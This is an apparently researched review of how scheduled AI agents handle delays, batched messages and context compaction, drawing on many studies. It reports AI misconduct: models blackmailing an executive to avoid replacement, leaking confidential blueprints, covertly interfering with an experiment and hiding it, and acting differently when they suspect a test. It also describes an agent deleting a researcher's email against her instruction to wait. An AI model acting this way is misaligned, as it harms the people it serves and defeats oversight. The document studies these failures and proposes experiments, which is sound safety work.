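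Good average results can hide bad runs. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams of GPT-5 mini agents had costs 33% below those of student teams. Across 30 identical games, however, their average cost was 3,927 and their worst was 8,644. With Qwen-3 4B, which had even lower costs, differences between runs grew both up the supply chain and over time. Taking the majority answer from 100 samples for each order didn't help, which suggests that the problem was the ordering policy and not random noise. A spending cap cut GPT-5 mini's costs by 25%. Unlike Jiang and colleagues, Long and colleagues found that information about stocks and goods on order brought little benefit and often made the swings worse.

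The most current evidence comes from Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026), in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*. They tested four recent models in a version of the game with daily orders and a port that might close. Each prompt showed the agent how much it already had on order. The last column applies their estimates to the paper example:

| Who orders | Share of goods on order counted | Boxes ordered when ten are needed |
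|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 69–90% | 11–14 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52–84% | 12–19 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 47–80% | 13–21 |
| People in Sterman's game | 34% | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | at most 27% | 37 or more |

Three of the four models therefore did better than people on this measure, though none counted everything. In normal conditions, none of the chains showed the classic swings, and orders varied less than customer demand at every company. The chains still cost 4% (Terra) to 77% (Sonnet) more than one run by a simple ordering rule, mainly because the Opus and Sonnet chains held more stock.

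The differences grew when the agents received a warning that a typhoon might close the port. The warning raised the average cost of all four chains, although only the increases for Opus and Sonnet were statistically significant. While the port was shut, the Sonnet agent at the importing company ordered about two extra units a day, none of which could arrive before the port reopened. Joo and colleagues suggest that daily decisions may encourage overreaction, since the agents placed another order each day under a warning. A heartbeat agent that finds the same alarming email in its transcript at every wake-up might likewise respond to it each time. The test used only ten patterns of demand and low reasoning effort, and higher effort may give different results.

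Smaller models did much worse in the *MANGO Arena* pilot (Amar, 2026). Orders from the retailers they ran varied 7 to 25 times as much as customer demand, largely because the agents ordered nothing for a while and then placed a large order. Two of the three models ordered nothing in 39% to 60% of their decisions. When Amar reran games with identical settings, one measure of this variation differed by a factor of up to 17, so a single run of such a test is weak evidence about a model.

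None of these experiments varied how often the agents woke. *LongBusBench* (2026), a simulated bus-control task, comes closer because it tested the effect of slow decisions. The agent took a median of 48 to 55 seconds to answer. Passengers waited 3% longer when the simulator kept running during that time than when the simulator paused, but the difference was not statistically significant. A delay of under a minute may be too short to matter for buses.

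*Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) simulated agents that followed simple rules and contained no language model. Agents that reacted whenever a signal crossed a threshold were always stable without delay, but 80% of runs ended in runaway swings with a delay of four steps, and 96% did with eight. Agents that ignored the signal remained stable, so the instability came from reacting to outdated information. *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026) put language models in a delayed loop, but outside code calculated the late corrections and the models were told to follow them. It therefore doesn't show whether a model using its own judgement would overcorrect.

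### Whether models notice that time has passed

The heating formula describes a controller with a fixed K and no foresight. A language model that knows it will next wake in four hours can instead set the heating to run for 1 hour 40 minutes and then switch off. It could also estimate the present temperature from an old reading and its own earlier commands. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) describes classical control methods that make such estimates, and notes that delayed actions degrade performance when the controller doesn't allow for them.

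To do any of this, the model needs the current time and a record of its past actions. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) points out that the model retains nothing between steps except what the surrounding software includes in its input.

Older models made poor use of the time even when they were told it. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models conversations in which a tool had already fetched information, such as a stock price, and the user asked about it after a gap of varying length. The model could answer from the transcript or call the tool again, and the researchers compared its choice with what people preferred. With a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65%, where guessing would score 50%. The Qwen3 models quoted a timestamp in their reasoning in fewer than 4% of cases.

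The models also called tools more often in longer conversations. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the models used the number of messages as a substitute for elapsed time. A scheduled agent that did this would misjudge how much time had passed, since a night can pass between two consecutive entries in its transcript. A general reminder to be aware of the time had little effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and additional training produced large gains in smaller open models.

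Newer models seem more alert to the problem. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026), a user resumes a conversation after a break. Four reasoning models called a clock tool in 157 of 168 replies when the user's message didn't give the date, and in 30 of 168 when it did. A fifth model almost never checked the time. An agent must also allow for the effects its earlier actions haven't had yet, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave little weight to its pending orders even when the prompt included the figure.

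### Waking when something changes

An agent can avoid some of these delays by waking when the error becomes large instead of at fixed times. Engineers call this *event-triggered control*. Åström and Bernhardsson (2002) compared it with periodic sampling in simple systems with random disturbances. In the most basic case, when both controllers act equally often, the periodic controller's average squared error is three times that of the event-triggered one.

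To derive the ratio, suppose the temperature drifts at random, so that the expected squared error grows by σ² per hour, and each wake-up immediately resets the error to zero. If an agent wakes on a timer every T hours, its expected squared error grows from 0 to σ²T between wake-ups and averages σ²T/2. An event-triggered agent wakes when the error reaches d in either direction. This takes d²/σ² hours on average, and the squared error averages d²/6. If both agents wake equally often on average, d² equals σ²T, so the event-triggered agent's average squared error is σ²T/6, a third of the timer's. Alternatively, it could match the timer's accuracy with a third as many wake-ups.

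This advantage in average error doesn't carry over to every goal. *Event-triggered control cannot improve the ℓ2 gain of h∞ optimal periodic control* (2023) uses a worst-case measure of how strongly disturbances affect a system, and shows that by this measure an event-triggered controller cannot both beat the best periodic controller and act less often on average.

*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that operate a computer through its screen. After each action, the agent waits until a separate watcher program detects that the screen has settled, rather than pausing for a fixed time. If the watcher never signals, the agent continues after a maximum wait.

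In *self-triggered control*, the controller uses its latest reading to work out how long it can safely sleep, and nothing monitors the system until it wakes. The heating agent would find the room 5 degrees too cold, set the heating to warm it by 3 degrees an hour, and ask to wake in 1 hour 40 minutes, when the room should reach its target. If somebody opened a window in the meantime, the agent wouldn't detect the change until it woke.

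*System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reproduces instructions for a coding agent that chooses how many seconds to wait before it next wakes. The instructions tell it to consider what it is waiting for, since checking an eight-minute software test every 60 seconds wastes most of the checks. The waiting tool in *SentinelBench* (2026), a benchmark for monitoring agents, follows a fixed rule instead. It reloads a web page after three minutes and then doubles the interval, up to a maximum of eight minutes.

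An agent that chooses when to wake has to judge durations well. In *AgentTime* (2026), many agents estimated how long they had been running by searching their own transcripts for clock readings, so their estimates may depend on what the software records. When the models in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) predicted how long their own agentic tasks would take, they overestimated by 5 to 10 times. If the heating agent overestimated the warming time by a factor of five, it would sleep for more than eight hours and wake to a room 20 degrees too hot.

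## Does reading events together make conflicts stand out?

An office agent that wakes at 10:30 can connect the price-list request with its correction before it sends anything. Another backlog might include one email saying that the company will shut the agent down that afternoon and another revealing that the manager responsible is having an affair. Together, those emails give the agent a motive and an opportunity for blackmail, and in 2025 tests several leading models resorted to blackmail in most runs. No published experiment appears to have varied only whether an agent reads such events together or one at a time. Existing studies each test part of the question, and their results suggest different answers.

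### Noticing, linking and acting

The hypothesis is that an agent is more likely to notice a conflict, and to act on it, if it reads the same events in one batch rather than as they arrive. Two events can conflict with each other, as the price-list emails do, or one event can conflict with the agent's standing instructions, as when a client asks for staff records that the owner has told the agent to keep private. Batching should matter mostly for conflicts between events, because an agent can see from a single email that a request breaks its instructions.

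Harm of the blackmail sort takes three steps. The agent has to notice the relevant events, link them into a motive and an opportunity, and then do something it has no authority to do. The chance of harm is the product of the three:

P(harm) = P(notice) × P(link, having noticed) × P(act, having linked)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent reading emails one at a time has chances of 50%, 20% and 10% at the three steps, so it causes harm in 1% of cases. If reading them together raises the first two chances to 80% and 50%, the rate rises to 4%, even though the model's tendency to misbehave hasn't changed. In the price-list case, however, the owner wants the agent to notice and link the emails, and the agent clearly has the authority to hold back the wrong list. Scheduling the agent to read emails together could therefore reduce everyday mistakes while making rare misconduct more common.

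The comparison also depends on whether the emails share a session. If each email starts an isolated session without notes, the agent can't link two emails. In a shared session, it eventually sees the same events as an agent that read them together, but its transcript also contains everything it wrote in between, and it may already have acted on the first email.

### Anthropic's email experiments

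In 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers for what it called "agentic misalignment". Each model played "Alex", an agent that oversaw a fictional company's email and could send messages without approval. The prompt contained the text of a set of company emails, some of them irrelevant. The model could learn from the emails that an executive named Kyle Johnson was about to replace it and was having an affair.

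Anthropic varied two possible motives separately. One was the threat of replacement. The other was a goal conflict, in which the model's instructions told it to serve American interests while the company was moving towards a global outlook. Each model had 100 runs per condition. With both motives present, five leading models blackmailed Johnson in 79% to 96% of runs:

| Model | Threat and goal conflict | Threat only | Neither |
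|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 0% |

Anthropic tested a goal conflict without a threat in a separate scenario, where a rival company asked for confidential blueprints. All 16 models leaked them, at rates from 4% to 100%. Instructing Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

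In the control runs, the sensitive personal information was still there, but no model used it for blackmail without a threat or a goal conflict. Each model had no cases in 100 runs, so its true rate is probably below 3%. So reading about the affair wasn't enough, and the models also needed a reason to exploit it. The experiments are a much weaker test of whether models notice the key facts, because the prompts made them hard to miss.

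Anthropic itself noted that the prompts put many important facts "right next to each other", which may have made the harmful options unusually salient. It also suggested a "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which a model may be inclined to use every detail it is given. This is close to the batching hypothesis, but Anthropic didn't vary how far apart the facts were, so its caveat remains untested.

An earlier demonstration suggests that a model can link facts without reading them side by side, at least within one session. Claude Sonnet 3.6 operated an email program through its screen and opened messages one after another. It found the shutdown plan, then the affair, and then sent Johnson a veiled threat. This was a single chosen example, so it doesn't show how often models do this.

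The researchers also built the scenarios to leave few alternatives. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment* quotes Aengus Lynch, who worked on the study, as saying that the team went through hundreds of prompts. They added an unreachable chief executive, failed attempts at persuasion and an imminent deadline until models treated harm as the only option. Some critics attributed the behavior to a line in the instructions about the model's ability to continue pursuing its goals, but Lynch replied that it persisted without the line. An ordinary half-hour backlog would rarely contain all the conditions in these prompts.

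### What changed in newer models

Later Claude models rarely misbehave in the original scenario. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute the earlier misbehavior mostly to gaps in safety training, which at the time of Claude 4 consisted largely of chats without tools. They think the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as fiction about AI often does. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If they are right, how a backlog is arranged could matter a good deal, because two shocking emails among a few dull ones look more like the start of a story than the same two in a busy inbox.

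Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an AI behaving well in similar scenarios, which only cut its average misbehavior rate from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the ethical reasoning behind the good behavior, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, worked just as well.

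This progress makes the original blackmail test poorly suited to studying batching, because a model that almost never blackmails can't show much difference between two schedules. A low score can also be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on similar scenarios, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when Anthropic suppressed its internal representations of being tested.

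That July 2026 follow-up includes a scenario closer to a scheduled wake-up. An agent at a fictional AI laboratory starts a session with little context and reads the messages accumulated in the team's Slack channels. It learns that it had objected to a planned experiment, that the project lead overruled it and restricted its posting rights, and that the experiment will start that night. Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs and concealed what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly once, and the other ten models never did. The models other than Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered openly in 80 of their 220 runs, altering or blocking the work without permission but telling the team.

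So an agent that catches up on many messages at once can still exceed its authority, although most of these models were open about it. The scenario doesn't show whether receiving the messages together made a difference, because no group of agents received the same messages one by one. In another scenario, the alarming facts emerged gradually over a long conversation, and the agent sent confidential information outside the company in 9 of 260 runs. That lower rate can't be attributed to gradual delivery, since the story and the forbidden act were also different. Lynch and colleagues also warn that they searched for scenarios that would make particular models fail. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in a test.

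### Delivering a task in pieces

The closest thing to a direct test of whether it matters if information arrives gradually or all at once used ordinary tasks that didn't tempt the model to misbehave. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split complete instructions for tasks such as writing code or solving arithmetic problems into short pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. For comparison, the model also received the same pieces as a list in a single message.

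Across 15 models and six tasks, average performance fell by 39% when the information came in pieces over several messages, and the gap between the best and worst runs of the same task grew much wider. Models that received the pieces together in a list scored 95% as high as they did with the original instruction, so the rewording explains little of the loss. Performance suffered even when the instruction was split into only two messages, though only two models were tested that way.

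The explanation is relevant to agents that handle events one at a time. The models often guessed at missing details, answered too early and then relied on that answer when new information contradicted it. Laban and Hayashi also tried repeating all the pieces together in a final message. This raised GPT-4o's average score on four tasks from 59% to 77%, compared with 91% when it received the pieces as a list at the start. The final message contained all the facts, so the remaining gap probably came from the model's earlier attempts. An office agent that had already dealt with the 10:04 email might also be slow to revise its view at 10:21.

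This supports the first half of the hypothesis, that models combine information better when it arrives together. But the analogy is loose, because the first piece of each instruction was deliberately vague, whereas most emails make sense on their own. The study scored whether answers were correct and didn't measure whether models noticed conflicts. The newest models it tested, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are well behind current ones.

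### How other items change a judgement

Reading items together can also change how a model judges each one, even when the items are unrelated. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) asked small open models to judge 2,000 items per task, first alone and then in random batches of 25. The tasks included deciding whether online comments were harmful and grading students' short answers. Moving an item to a different random batch changed 11% to 22% of these decisions. One model marked a correct answer as correct when it saw the answer alone and in one batch, but as only partly correct in two other batches. Renaming the items or rewording the instructions had a much smaller effect.

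Batching also made some models flag fewer comments as harmful. Gemma-4 flagged 49% of comments when it read them one at a time and 31% in batches, and Granite's share fell from 59% to 43%. The other models for which Xie and Alanwar give figures hardly changed. An office agent that behaved like Gemma-4 would let more suspicious emails pass if it read them together after a long sleep than if each email woke it.

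Overall accuracy barely changed, because the changed decisions included both new errors and corrections. A company that checked only average accuracy before moving from single emails to half-hour batches could easily miss the difference. On an easy task, star ratings of reviews, a new batch changed only 3% to 4% of decisions. On the harder tasks, larger models of up to 32 billion parameters were somewhat steadier, with 6% to 15% of decisions changing, but Xie and Alanwar tested no frontier models.

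In a different task, screening papers for literature reviews, batching made one model flag more items. *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (Hida, Ribeiro and Hida, 2026) compared two models' decisions when they judged papers one at a time and 20 at a time. Batching changed 6% to 27% of Llama 3.3 70B's decisions and 1% to 14% of GPT-5 mini's, depending on the review. When few papers were relevant, Llama included more papers in batches. In the one review where about half were relevant, its inclusion rate fell by 25 percentage points. Hida and colleagues suggest that the model may drift towards a middling share of positive answers in each batch. Real conflicts are rare in an office inbox, so a similar drift would produce extra warnings, many of them false. In one review, Llama changed 101 papers from "exclude" to "include", and only 29 of those changes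 were right.

Models also reason less about each item in a batch. *Batch Prompting Suppresses Overthinking Reasoning Under Constraint* (2025) reports that when a reasoning model received 15 questions at once, its total token use fell from about 3,800 to 840 per question, while accuracy improved. Much of the reduction came from less repetitive second-guessing. The questions were separate problems, so it is unknown whether shorter reasoning would also make a model less likely to connect two distant emails.

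### How a batch can hide a conflict

A model may not mention that two statements in the same input contradict each other. Kurfalı and Östling (2025), in *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, placed three mutually exclusive statements in long documents and varied their position, repetition and layout. The models almost always picked one answer with confidence and gave no sign of uncertainty.

Kurfalı (2026) calls this "conflict blindness" in a later talk. It differs from hallucination because part of the text does support the answer. It also happens without a prompt to look for contradictions, which researchers include in some tests but a heartbeat agent usually doesn't get. OpenClaw's sample checklist, for instance, had no instruction to compare messages. An owner could add one, at the risk of more false alarms.

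Long inputs make conflicts even harder to notice. Bianchi and colleagues found in *Lost in the Haystack: Smaller Needles are More Difficult for LLMs to Find* (2025) that models have more trouble finding a relevant passage among irrelevant text when the passage is short, as a one-line cancellation is. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) tested four models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, and reports that their reliability varied with how the facts were distributed through a long input. In a backlog as large as the 96 events after the eight-hour outage, compaction may also remove one of the two messages before the model can compare them.

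Batching could therefore help an agent notice conflicts with a small backlog but hinder it with a large one. An agent may easily notice a conflict among six emails that fit on a page but miss it among 96. Because the backlog grows in proportion to the wake interval, lengthening the interval might help at first but eventually make conflicts harder to notice. No study has established where the turning point lies, and it probably depends on the model.

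A designer can also group events by subject instead of by time. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) describes an agent that investigates intruders who open decoy files in cloud storage. The software collects related events until the activity pauses, then gives the agent the whole sequence at once. Its designers chose not to send events one at a time because the agent would lose the information in their order, and they chose not to use a fixed schedule because it would cause delay. They didn't measure whether the agent reached better conclusions this way. A similar design for the office agent would group the two price-list emails together and leave out the newsletters.

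### Conflicts that end before the agent wakes

Some conflicts end before the agent wakes. Suppose an email at 10:04 tells an office agent that the company will replace it that evening, and another at 10:21 cancels the plan. An agent that wakes for each email has a possible motive to resist being replaced for 17 minutes, while one that wakes at 10:30 learns of the plan and its cancellation together.

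The formula for outdated copies in the previous section also gives the share of reversals that arrive before the agent wakes. If reversals come at random times, an hour after the original message on average, a 30-minute interval catches 21% of them in the same batch as the original, and a three-hour interval catches 68%. A longer interval therefore spares the agent some crises that are soon called off, but it also delays the response to real ones.

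The agent benefits only if it acts on the latest message, which models don't always do. *Unable to Forget* (2025) tested models by giving them a stream of values, each replacing an earlier one under the same label, and then asking for the final value. Wrong answers tended to be values that later entries had replaced. According to the summary in *Learning to Forget* (2026), accuracy fell steadily towards zero with the logarithm of the number of replaced values, even though the right answer came immediately before the question. Telling the models to ignore the old values helped only slightly.

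*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) found that older information interfered with newer information more than the reverse in all 39 models it tested. More than 97% of the wrong answers showed no sign of uncertainty. *When Context Changes* (2026) notes that both the old and the new statement remain in the model's input, so the model still has access to the correction. These tests used many more updates than a typical email thread contains. A current model would probably handle one clear correction to a price list, but a thread with fifteen revisions of a delivery date is closer to the experiments. Waking the agent for each event doesn't avoid the problem if the wake-ups share a session, because the old values accumulate in the transcript.

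### What studies of people suggest

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, studied a similar question in people by asking students what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw only one dictionary offered $24 if it was the new-looking one and $20 if it was the torn one. Students who saw both offered $19 for the new-looking one and $27 for the torn one. The number of entries meant little to students who had no other dictionary to compare. Likewise, a supplier's quote might look normal to an agent until it reads a second quote at half the price.

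Seeing things together doesn't always lead people to combine them. Tversky and Kahneman (1981) gave people two choices on the same page, one between a certain gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and the other between a certain loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people, 73%, took the certain gain and gambled on the loss. Together, those choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite choices would win $250 or lose $750 with the same probabilities, which is better in either case. When the researchers added up the amounts in advance, everyone chose the better combination. In *Choice Bracketing* (1999), Read, Loewenstein and Rabin use the term "narrow bracketing" for considering decisions one at a time, and argue that people do it partly because decisions tend to reach them that way. Everyone in the gambling example had read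 both choices, which suggests that an agent could also notice two events without linking them.

How often people check results can also change how they respond to them. Benartzi and Thaler (1995) argued that investors who dislike losses and check their shares often will find shares less attractive, because they see more short-term falls. In a laboratory test, Gneezy and Potters (1997) offered a bet that lost the stake two times out of three and otherwise paid a profit of two and a half times the stake. People who bet one round at a time risked about 50% of their money on average, compared with 67% for those who bet on three rounds at a time. Three equal bets together lose money only 30% of the time, compared with 67% for a single bet.

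An agent that reads every daily fall in sales as it arrives might similarly react more strongly than one that reads the weekly total. In the betting experiment, people in the three-round group saw their results less often but also had fewer chances to change their bets, which complicates the comparison. A longer interval between heartbeats likewise changes both what the agent reads together and how often it can act. Models don't have a human investor's memory or feelings about losses, so these studies are more useful for suggesting experiments than for predicting how agents will behave.

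### An experiment that would isolate batching

A clean test would give agents the same events and change only how they arrive. Each scenario could contain 12 emails, two of which matter only in combination:

| Condition | What the agent receives | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Singly | 12 emails, one at a time, in one session | The starting point |
| Together | The same emails in the same order, in one message, with the two key emails adjacent | Delivery, against "singly" |
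| Spread apart | As "together", but with eight other emails between the key ones | Spacing, against "together" |
| With filler | As "together", plus 84 routine emails | Dilution, against "together" |

If batching itself makes conflicts stand out, agents in the "spread apart" condition should still notice more conflicts than agents that read emails one at a time. If they don't, the advantage came from the conflicting emails being close together. The filler condition tests whether either effect would persist in an inbox as full as the one after the eight-hour outage.

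Agents that receive the emails one at a time get 12 turns to act, while agents that receive them together get one. To keep this difference from deciding the result, the researchers could let every agent reply to the same neutral message at the end and count actions before and after it separately. Each scenario should also have a harmless version (such as the corrected price list), a version without a motive, and a version in which a later email withdraws the threat.

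*Gaia2*, a 2026 test environment, is a possible starting point. It queues notifications by time and adds them to the agent's input at the start of each step. Its settings already determine which events produce notifications, so researchers would mainly need to hold some notifications back and release them together.

The experiment needs separate scores for noticing, linking and acting. Researchers can check whether the agent mentions both key emails and whether it connects them, but they can't ask it about a conflict beforehand without alerting it to the conflict. For acting, *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) counts a response as blackmail only if the model contacts the person and implies that it will release the information unless they comply. Considering blackmail doesn't count, and neither does telling someone else the secret, as Claude Sonnet 3.6 did when it emailed Johnson's wife in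 one of Anthropic's runs. The experiment would therefore need a broader category for other unauthorised acts.

Telling a 5% rate of misconduct from a 10% rate takes about 435 runs per condition. The calculation uses the usual standards, a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With p₁ = 0.05, p₂ = 0.10 and their average p = 0.075, the number of runs is:

n = [1.96√(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

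Four conditions would need 1,740 runs per model, or about 2,320 with a stricter significance threshold to account for three comparisons. The 20 runs per model in Lynch and colleagues' study are far too few for this purpose, since a model that misbehaves 5% of the time would show no misconduct in 36% of samples of that size. Noticing the conflict should be easier to measure because it is more common. Distinguishing a 20% rate from a 40% rate takes only about 82 runs per condition.

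The runs should cover many scenarios, for example 15 runs on each of 29, because hundreds of runs on one scenario would mostly show how models respond to that scenario. If results vary a lot between scenarios, the total number of runs would have to be larger. Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. Laban and Hayashi estimate that their 200,000 simulated conversations cost about $5,000, although each run with tools and newer models would cost more.

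A harder problem is that two dramatic emails side by side may look like a test. In a variant of Anthropic's 2025 experiment that asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was being evaluated, the model blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was a test. If adjacent emails made models more suspicious, the models could notice and link the events more often but misbehave less, and researchers would wrongly conclude that batching was harmless. Researchers could reduce this risk by using less dramatic conflicts, such as an expense claim that contradicts a manager's calendar, and by recording how often models in each condition mention being tested.

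## What is lost when the backlog is too large to read at once?

At 1,500 tokens per event, the office agent finds about 9,000 tokens of new text after a normal 30-minute sleep. After a 48-hour gap it finds 576 events, or 864,000 tokens, which nearly fills a one-million-token context window. When the window runs out of room, the software has to drop some of the text or shorten it, which is called compaction. In several experiments, the owner's restrictions on the agent were among the first things lost. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent deleted email belonging to a Meta alignment researcher who had told it to wait for her approval, and she blamed compaction for the mistake.

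### How quickly a session fills

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) lists context windows of 400,000 tokens for GPT-5.3-Codex and about a million for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Most agent software compacts the session once it fills 90% to 95% of the window.

| Time since last wake-up | Events | Tokens | Share of a one-million-token window |
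|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 6 | 9,000 | 1% |
| 8 hours | 96 | 144,000 | 14% |
| 48 hours | 576 | 864,000 | 86% |

With a threshold of 90%, the 48-hour backlog leaves 36,000 tokens for everything else, or about 60 per event. The agent's own notes and tool calls would probably use those up. If the agent wakes in a shared session that already holds 100,000 tokens, it reaches the threshold before it has read all the email. With a 400,000-token window, it reads at most 240 emails before then.

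Unlike isolated sessions, a shared session also fills up without an outage. New email adds 18,000 tokens an hour no matter how often the agent wakes, so a one-million-token session reaches the threshold after about 50 hours.

### Dropping, splitting or summarizing

If the software does nothing, the model provider rejects the oversized request and the session stalls, as Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction* explains.

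The simplest remedy is truncation, which usually removes the oldest text, where the owner's instructions often are. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave models a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, followed by routine work. The software then shortened the transcript, and a user asked for something the rule prohibited. Models broke the rule in 38% of runs when the software kept only recent messages and in 26% when a model summarized the transcript. They never broke it when the software kept the oldest message as well as the recent ones.

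The agent could also read the backlog in parts. Many mailbox tools already return email a page at a time, but each page stays in the transcript, so paging only postpones the problem. Starting a fresh session for each part solves it. The office agent could read 576 emails in 24 sessions of 36,000 tokens each, but if the price list and its correction were in different sessions, it could connect them only through notes.

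The software can also replace old tool results with placeholders and leave the owner's messages alone. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which this worked as well as summarizing on coding tasks and cost less. The paper suggests that constraints are lost through rewriting text rather than shortening it. Chen's truncation result counts against that as a general claim, because cutting the wrong text also removes the rule.

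### The deletion of Summer Yue's email

Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, had used OpenClaw on a small "toy" inbox for weeks before using it on her real one. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, she says she asked the agent to check the real inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". According to Landymore's *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*, she sent the request over WhatsApp, so this was not a scheduled wake-up.

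The agent started deleting anyway. A screenshot shows Yue asking at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing, then sending three more messages by 6:03 ordering it to stop. One of the agent's commands, labelled "Nuclear option", was meant to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on its keep list. Yue couldn't stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini it was running on. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she killed all the processes there.

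Yue said her real inbox "was too huge and triggered compaction", during which the agent lost her instruction. This fits OpenClaw's documentation from that month, which describes compaction as on by default and leaving recent messages intact. An instruction given before a large volume of email would have been in the older part that compaction summarized. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that the instruction also existed only in the chat.

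*A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* reports that TechCrunch couldn't verify what happened and that Yue didn't answer its request for comment. The role of compaction is her own diagnosis. She had beforehand deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find, but said she might have missed something and hadn't figured that part out.

Reports also differ on the damage. The agent's apology mentions "hundreds of emails". Çıtak's *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (2026) puts the number at over 200, while IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* puts it in the thousands. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent tried to delete emails.

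It is also unclear why the stop messages failed. Commenters told Yue that OpenClaw has a hard-coded response to a plain "stop", which her longer messages may not have triggered. When she later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it replied that it did and that it had violated the instruction. This reply is only weak evidence against her explanation, because her question had just reminded the agent of the instruction.

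### Recreating the incident

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether compaction could cause such deletions in a similar situation. An agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b had to review 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens, and suggest deletions without acting on them. The software compacted the session into a summary once it passed 100,000 tokens. The researchers made 20 of these summaries and continued from each one five times, with a message such as "Keep going."

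The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted email in 30 of the 100 continuations. The rule was missing from the summary in 75 continuations, and the agent deleted email in 28 of those (37%). Where the rule had survived, the rate was 8%, though that figure comes from only five summaries. The experiment makes Yue's explanation plausible but can't confirm it.

### Why the task survives and the restriction doesn't

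A model's summary mainly records what the model needs to carry on: the goal, the progress so far and the next steps. Salle and colleagues suggest that a restriction is easy to leave out because the agent can continue without it, though not correctly. The agent can also often work out a lost task from its surroundings. A half-sorted inbox and a list of emails to delete make the task fairly obvious, but nothing in the inbox shows that the owner wanted to be asked first.

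Records of real coding sessions show the same pattern. Salle and colleagues extracted 269 user instructions from 44 sessions and checked whether each was still in the next summary. Overall, 19% were missing. The summaries lost only 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An instruction like "Ask before acting" falls into one of the two categories that were lost more often.

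A large backlog makes the model more likely to lose an instruction when it summarizes, because more text separates the instruction from the summary. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests on 100,000-token transcripts, gpt-oss-120b kept 36% of rules from the first user message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the most recent one. Halving the transcript raised the figure for the first message to 59% and hardly changed the figure for the most recent.

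The summaries also stayed about the same length, typically a few hundred tokens, however much text they replaced. A 600-token summary of the office agent's 48-hour backlog would have about one token per email, and the owner's instructions would have to fit in the same 600 tokens.

### How many restrictions survive

Wang and colleagues inserted rules into long transcripts and found that the summarizing methods they tested kept 17% on average. Salle and colleagues instead used a programming task with three rules against cheating, and checked which of them each summary contained:

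| Model writing the summary | Tokens before compaction | Rules in the summary | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 100,000 | 0–36% | Wang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 220,000 | 7–98% | Wang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 160,000–380,000 | 9% | Salle and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | 160,000–380,000 | 41% | Salle and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 160,000–380,000 | 83% | Salle and colleagues |

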